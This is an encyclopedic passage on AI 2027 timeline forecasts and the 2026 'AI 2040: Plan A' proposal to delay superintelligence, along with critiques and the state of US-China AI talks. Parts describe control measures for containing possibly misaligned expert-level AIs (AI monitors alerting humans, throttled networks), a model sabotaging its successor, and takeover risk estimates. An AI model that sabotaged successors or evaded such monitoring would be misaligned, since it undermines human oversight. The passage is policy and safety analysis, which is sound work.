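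A speedup of 1 means AI gives no help, so the simple version of the method tracks the gain above 1 and assumes it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding 2 times as fast, that the gain was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is roughly 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

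The answer depends heavily on the first two numbers:

| Doubling time of the gain | If coding is now 2 times as fast | If coding is now 1.2 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | November 2027 | July 2028 |
| 5 months | May 2028 | May 2029 |
| 8 months | June 2029 | January 2031 |

The 1.2 figure is the top of the range in a study by METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the power-seeking tests at ARC that Larsen had doubted in 2022. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the other extreme, Anthropic's staff reported in surveys that their speedup had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo's group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was unusually far ahead of the trend, and he settled on 5 months, partly to defer to more cautious colleagues.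 So the central inputs are judgements about how much to discount people's impressions of their own productivity.

In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more coding tasks, and AI's contributions to research speed up further progress. The model now includes the time a company needs to retrain its systems with better algorithms, which slows takeoff somewhat and lets the group estimate the effect of restricting compute. The forecasters run it in two other ways, one based on time horizons and one on the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs to all of them.

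Lifland set his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown flaws and possible shortages of training data. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government steps in to slow it.

### How the scenario has fared

The group has also been grading AI 2027 against events. In an early assessment, it estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that the speedup from AI in software research was only 17% of what the group had expected by then. In August 2026 it revised the overall figure to 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

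The authors judged the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate, and the leading companies' revenue overtook the scenario's figure. The mid-2026 predictions were less accurate. China had not merged its AI companies or given their compute overriding priority, though its best models were about as far behind as predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain's security could by then stop cybercrime syndicates and disgruntled employees, but Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure even against current AI agents. The largest numerical miss was on how much the public cared about AI, which had not increased in the survey the authors had picked to track it. They said AI did seem much more salient to them. A reader answered that people who forecast AI for a living mostly hear from others who are excited or worried about it.

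Forecasters may be generous when they grade their own predictions, and the percentage depends on which metrics they choose. METR's results from November 2026 provide an outside check, but not a fully independent one, because Jurkovic contributed to both those results and the timelines supplement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended METR's tests to tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. The original results had shown time horizons doubling every four months. AI is still improving exponentially on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people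 take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

These are still tests with clean instructions and a definite answer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole work instead of running an automatic check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with what OpenAI and Google had measured on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon forecast in AI 2027 was 111 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 114 times as long as Google's. The gap for OpenAI had been widening since June.

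Naam's comparison is a serious problem for using time horizons to measure how much of a job AI can do alone. It weakens the scenario's mechanism less, because an agent that fails half its assignments can still speed up the person supervising it. METR looked for that effect at Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It thought AI was probably responsible for much of the change, though it had no decisive evidence. Its broader estimate was that the pace had doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that events were several months ahead of AI 2027.

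His conclusion can be checked against the scenario's own definition. If algorithms supply half of normal progress and compute growth is steady, a multiplier of *m* makes total progress 0.5 + 0.5*m* times as fast. Doubling the total requires an *m* of 3, which OpenBrain reaches in January 2027. If AI caused only half of the added progress, *m* is 2, about what OpenBrain has at the end of 2026. At the bottom of METR's range, *m* is at most 1.6, close to the scenario's figure for early 2026. Mowshowitz's reading is therefore possible but uncertain. AI's effect on research was the scenario's worst-scoring prediction in the early grading, but it now looks roughly on schedule.

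Research taste is probably the weakest link. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Halstead had cited unpublished results in which a recent model matched experts' research taste, but on tasks with verifiable answers. Developers improve their models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is hard when it takes a year to learn whether a research direction was good. If taste keeps lagging, companies could automate nearly all their coding and still have to wait for people to choose what to build, and Larsen's forecast of the early 2030s would look more plausible than Kokotajlo's of 2028.

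### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, reject the framing as well as the dates. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity, which factories took decades to exploit because they had to be redesigned around it. They argue that a capable model changes little until firms build products on it, workers learn to use them and regulators allow them in risky settings. Because institutions take each of these steps slowly, they expect there to be time to correct mistakes. Kapoor was unsurprised by METR's results on judgement and welcomed the more open-ended tests.

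Alexander accepts much of this in *My AI Opinions* but argues that superhuman AI could arrive before ordinary AI has finished spreading. He gives a 50% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs to being clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields in less than four years, and a 25% chance that it will do so in less than one. He reasons that AI went from below a child's level to an expert's within a few years in many fields, and that the remaining distance is shorter. His median estimate for how long AI will take to spread through the economy is longer than four years.

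The reply works best for the scenario's events inside AI companies, which adopt their own tools immediately and need nobody's permission to automate their research. It works less well after 2027, when the scenario requires robots, factories and new medicines to appear almost as quickly as software. Readers questioned the authors about this soon after publication. One noted that in the compute supplement, the supply of compute grows by a factor of only 2.25 a year because chip factories are slow to build, and asked why the same delays did not hold back everything else.

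## Plan A, the 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040

In the endings of AI 2027, either a misaligned AI or a handful of people take control of the world. On 9 July 2026, Larsen and five co-authors published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of what they would like to happen instead. Larsen is the first-named author, and the others are Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. According to the AI Futures Project's launch post, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the scenario, but the US and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. Larsen told Axios' *First look* that he wanted the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

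### A recommendation written as a story

Plan A is a recommendation, so its story gives the United States a government that makes good decisions. Every other government behaves as the authors think it really would, including cheating when that would benefit it. The authors do not expect anyone to carry out the plan as written, but they present the consequences of doing so as predictions.

They chose this form because they think most AI policies fail what they call scenario scrutiny. Trying to write a detailed, believable account of a policy succeeding often reveals that it is less likely to work than it seemed, or that it has side effects its supporters left out. They suspect that people rarely try this because it exposes the weaknesses of their own favourite ideas. Writing such an account takes guesswork, but the US military accepts the same kind of guesswork when it games out a war over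 Taiwan.

Séb Krier objected that it is easy to design a story that favours a particular outcome, and that so much detail can make the scenario seem more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agreed that events would never follow the plan exactly and said the value was in the planning. Krier is right that one success story cannot show that a plan will probably succeed, though writing it can reveal where the plan would fail. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026), published the day after the scenario, asked for competing scenarios based on other proposals, which nobody had publicly worked out in similar depth.

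### From the deal to superintelligence

The turning point comes in 2029, when the United States and China agree to stop racing. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a co-author, explains the authors' reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). They think China would accept because its leaders share some American fears about AI and because China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

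Neither government trusts the other, so each declares its data centres and lets the other inspect them. New AI chips are easy to control because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. To find the chips already in use, the two countries look for data centres that need as much electricity as a power plant produces, and trace the remaining chips through sales records. Plan A estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. Kokotajlo estimated in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

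The countries then stop training any new models. Companies can still run the models they have, so customers keep their service while monitors check that the chips do nothing else. Training resumes in January 2030, once both sides are confident in their protections against theft of model weights. Larsen says this date could slip without harming the plan, but the two sides need to agree eventually on whether theft is possible.

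From then on, companies have to publish their AI research, including their algorithms and training methods, a policy Plan A calls total research transparency. They keep the weights secret, because a hidden project could use a copy to start its own intelligence explosion, and because users could strip out the safeguards. Publishing the research lets outsiders spot dangerous methods, which the countries can then agree to ban. It also makes racing less attractive, since a company shares every discovery with its competitors, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a mostly admiring guide, says the scenario has too little about rewarding safety research, even though the plan succeeds only if someone solves alignment.

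During the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same pace. The economy is still growing about 85% a year by 2032–33, and countries use tradable compute permits to cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. A citizen's dividend tied to the supply of compute supports the rest. It rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

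In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the top human experts, the countries stop raising the limit. They do not assume these systems are aligned. Guards search people entering and leaving the data centres, and the network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and alert human monitors. Alexander says these measures would fail against a superintelligence but could, with enough care, contain a system no smarter than the best people. Billions of copies of the expert-level AIs then work on alignment, starting with how to make themselves trustworthy enough to do the rest honestly. Kokotajlo doubts human researchers alone could finish in a decade, but he thinks a billion aligned, expert-level AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people might do it in a few years.

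Around 2040, researchers become certain that the AIs are aligned, and governments give the AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and similar dangers but keep control of ordinary policy. The AIs build superintelligence only after this. The plan lets countries continue the delay indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so the date is less important.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

In Plan A, the world keeps building data centres throughout the 2030s, and countries could use them to race much faster if the deal collapsed. Plan A therefore includes a way to undo the build-up. China puts its new data centres in Canada and the US puts its own in Mongolia, where the other country's army can reach them. If the deal ends, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips there to keep them out of American hands. The US likewise destroys its chips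 in Mongolia. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. Each country keeps some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, so that both would return to roughly the compute they had before the deal.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests. He also thinks such exposed sites could tempt a country to strike first, or to destroy them during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because enough weapons can survive an attack to retaliate. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the countries have no agreed way to settle a dispute before they start destroying chips. One of the scenario's authors replied on LessWrong that the group had debated how much structure to impose and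 would welcome a better design.

### Plans B, C, D and S

The name comes from a list of plans the group used internally. Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow who worked with the group, described the first four in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, before the scenario came out. Larsen's follow-up defines Plan S.

| Plan | Who sets the pace | What makes time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US, China and other countries, by agreement | A verified slowdown of about ten years |
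| B | The US government, without a strong international deal | A lead of at least a year, which it builds partly by sabotaging rivals and then spends on alignment research |
| C | One or more companies with some concern about alignment | Whatever lead they can gain by gathering compute |
| D | Companies racing each other, with an unconcerned leader | Very little, apart from a handful of employees working on the risks |
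| S | Governments | A halt to all frontier progress for at least a few years |

Marsh thought Plan C or D most likely and Plan A least likely. Plan B worried him because he saw no good way out of it. The US would have to impose its will on China, hand control to AIs that might be misaligned, or strike a deal later, when there would be many more chips to find. China might also escalate towards war before any of this happened.

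Plan S is a closer competitor. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from MIRI, where Larsen once did research, proposed something similar in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would halt dangerous advances but allow current, safe uses of AI. Larsen and his co-authors prefer Plan A because they think a halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, restarting the race. They also estimate that a covert project using the missing 1.5% of chips could start an intelligence explosion after a little more than a decade. They want to use that time to solve alignment with the help of expert-level AIs. They acknowledge that anyone who trusts the treaty more, or those AIs less, should choose Plan S. In 2023, Larsen already had doubts about temporary pauses.

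The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to the odds in Russian roulette. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

### How much time less compute buys

Larsen says restricting compute is the main way to slow AI progress. His group estimates that a company with a tenth of the compute for research and development would take 6 times as long to go through the intelligence explosion, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

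The calculation in *How much slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute?* assumes that the company makes equal cuts to its experiments, its automated researchers and its training runs. Suppose that a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort by a factor of 10^*a*, where *a* is less than 1 because research does not depend on compute alone. The company also has less compute for training, so it needs better software to reach the same capability, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. If *b* measures how quickly they get harder, the slowdown *N* is

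*N* = 10^((*a* + *b*)/(1 + *b*)).

When *b* is close to zero, *N* is just the loss of research effort, 10^*a*. When *b* is large, *N* approaches the full factor of 10. For example, the invented values *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.8 give a slowdown of 6. The group is unsure of its estimate mainly because it does not know how fast software is improving today. If the cut came two years before AI could automate coding, the slowdown would fall to about 5.

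### Dry tinder

More compute has the opposite effect, which is the basis of perhaps the most serious objection to Plan A, made by Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. The tinder is compute that companies are barred from using for dangerous research but could quickly redirect to it. Davidson calculates that the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion 5 times as fast, one that would have lasted a year takes about two weeks in 2033 (365/5² days) and 14 hours in 2040 (365/5⁴ days). The 2040 figure extrapolates from an estimate for one tenfold increase to four of them, but even two weeks would be bad enough. Someone who broke the deal could also use all the banned algorithms,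 because companies would already have published them.

The plan therefore relies on the threat to destroy compute. Davidson doubts that countries could detect cheating and act on it within days, and he doubts even more that they would choose to. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would, under Plan A, deter a country from punishing a cheat, since destroying a rival's data centres means losing its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would by then make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, which would require a great deal of trust in them.

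Davidson would rather begin by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly, because governments could allow more building later but would find it very hard to make anyone tear down existing facilities. Larsen wrote that a version of this might be easier to enforce and listed it among the scenarios he would like to see. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors defended the original choice, arguing that algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects. Extra compute also lets companies use large models that reason in readable text, while getting more out of the same chips may require models whose reasoning people cannot follow. Davidson accepts that these are real drawbacks of his approach.

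In a supplement quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Larsen argues that building the data centres is a good idea only if rapid scaling has large benefits, verification is reliable and the mutual destruction of compute is reliable. If Davidson is right to doubt the last condition, the plan should drop the data centres but could keep the slowdown. Davidson is sympathetic to the slowdown, but he also worries that China would nearly catch up on compute and gain access to every published algorithm, leaving it much stronger if the deal failed.

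### Selective optimism

Richard Ngo, a part-time consultant to the AI Futures Project, criticised the scenario for selective optimism. The group paid him for the critique but did not review it. He thinks the scenario makes it hard to tell what its authors want from what they merely consider feasible. Alignment becomes a science in 2038 and governments hand over power in 2040, which Ngo thinks is far too quick for ordinary people to understand and consent to. He also doubts that even enthusiasts for fast progress want five centuries of science in five years. He advised the authors to remove every date after the deal. They kept the dates, but Alexander reports that they regard the pace as provisional and would recommend going slower if that proved safer.

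Ngo also thinks Plan A takes the race with China too much for granted. He expects AI to cause enough political trouble inside both the US and China to make their leaders cautious, and he worries that treating the two as adversaries could help make them adversaries. He is also sceptical of a fast takeoff, because AI has changed the world much less than its test scores suggested it would. Kokotajlo replied by pointing to AI companies' revenue and arguing that using AI to speed up AI research is itself a real-world effect, probably the most important one.

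Other readers doubted the politics. One commenter on the launch post argued that a government convinced that superintelligence was near would take over the AI companies rather than leave them in private hands. A co-author admitted on LessWrong that Plan A "probably won't happen", because it depends on the US government deciding to change course. The co-author expected political will to grow as AI affected more people, but thought covert projects would be much more dangerous if the deal began during an intelligence explosion. Larsen called the plan's treatment of American government especially uncertain and outside the group's main expertise. One alternative he lists is a "domestic-first" version, in which the US regulates its own companies and seeks a deal later if it still needs one. The others are treaties limiting each country's stock of AI chips and a single international project that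 would stay well ahead of all others.

### Slowing down at home first

Kokotajlo now also thinks the US should regulate first and then invite China to match it. The AI Futures Project developed this idea in the summer of 2026 in response to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, according to the think tank IFP. They did not sign the proposals in *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project put together in about a week and called tentative.

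The simplest of these is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. A looser rule would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving models. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so they would gain little by passing off other research as safety work, and inspectors would not need to decide what counts as safety. Alternatively, the government could bar companies from using an AI in their research until at least nine months after it finished training. That would also delay when a model could sabotage its successor.

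The group would eventually like to limit risk directly, using outside assessors' estimates of the danger from each company's work. In its example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation reduces that chance to around 40% by limiting each of three companies to a risk of roughly 1% per month. Over 18 months, this limit does allow about that much risk (1 − 0.97^18, or 42%). But the rule is supposed to make takeoff longer. If it added a year, the same limit would allow a 60% risk, and the government would have to set it closer to 0.6% to keep the total near 40%.

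The group thinks the US can gain at most about a year by acting alone. It estimates that China would take roughly that long to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. Its members agree that strict limits should apply by the time AI can automate coding, and that the government should try out moderate limits now. They disagree about whether strict limits would be worthwhile now.

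Readers of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that no existing law clearly allows any of this. One estimated that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, possibly after the group's own dates for automated coding. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Readers also noted that the proposed inspections are modeled on METR's access to Anthropic, which is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it just when an inspection became inconvenient. The SAFE AI Act would address that objection by placing government evaluators inside companies by law.

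### What the US and China have agreed

IFP recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the US announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

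Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The announced terms do not commit either country to declare its data centres, admit inspectors or limit training, which are the first steps of Plan A.
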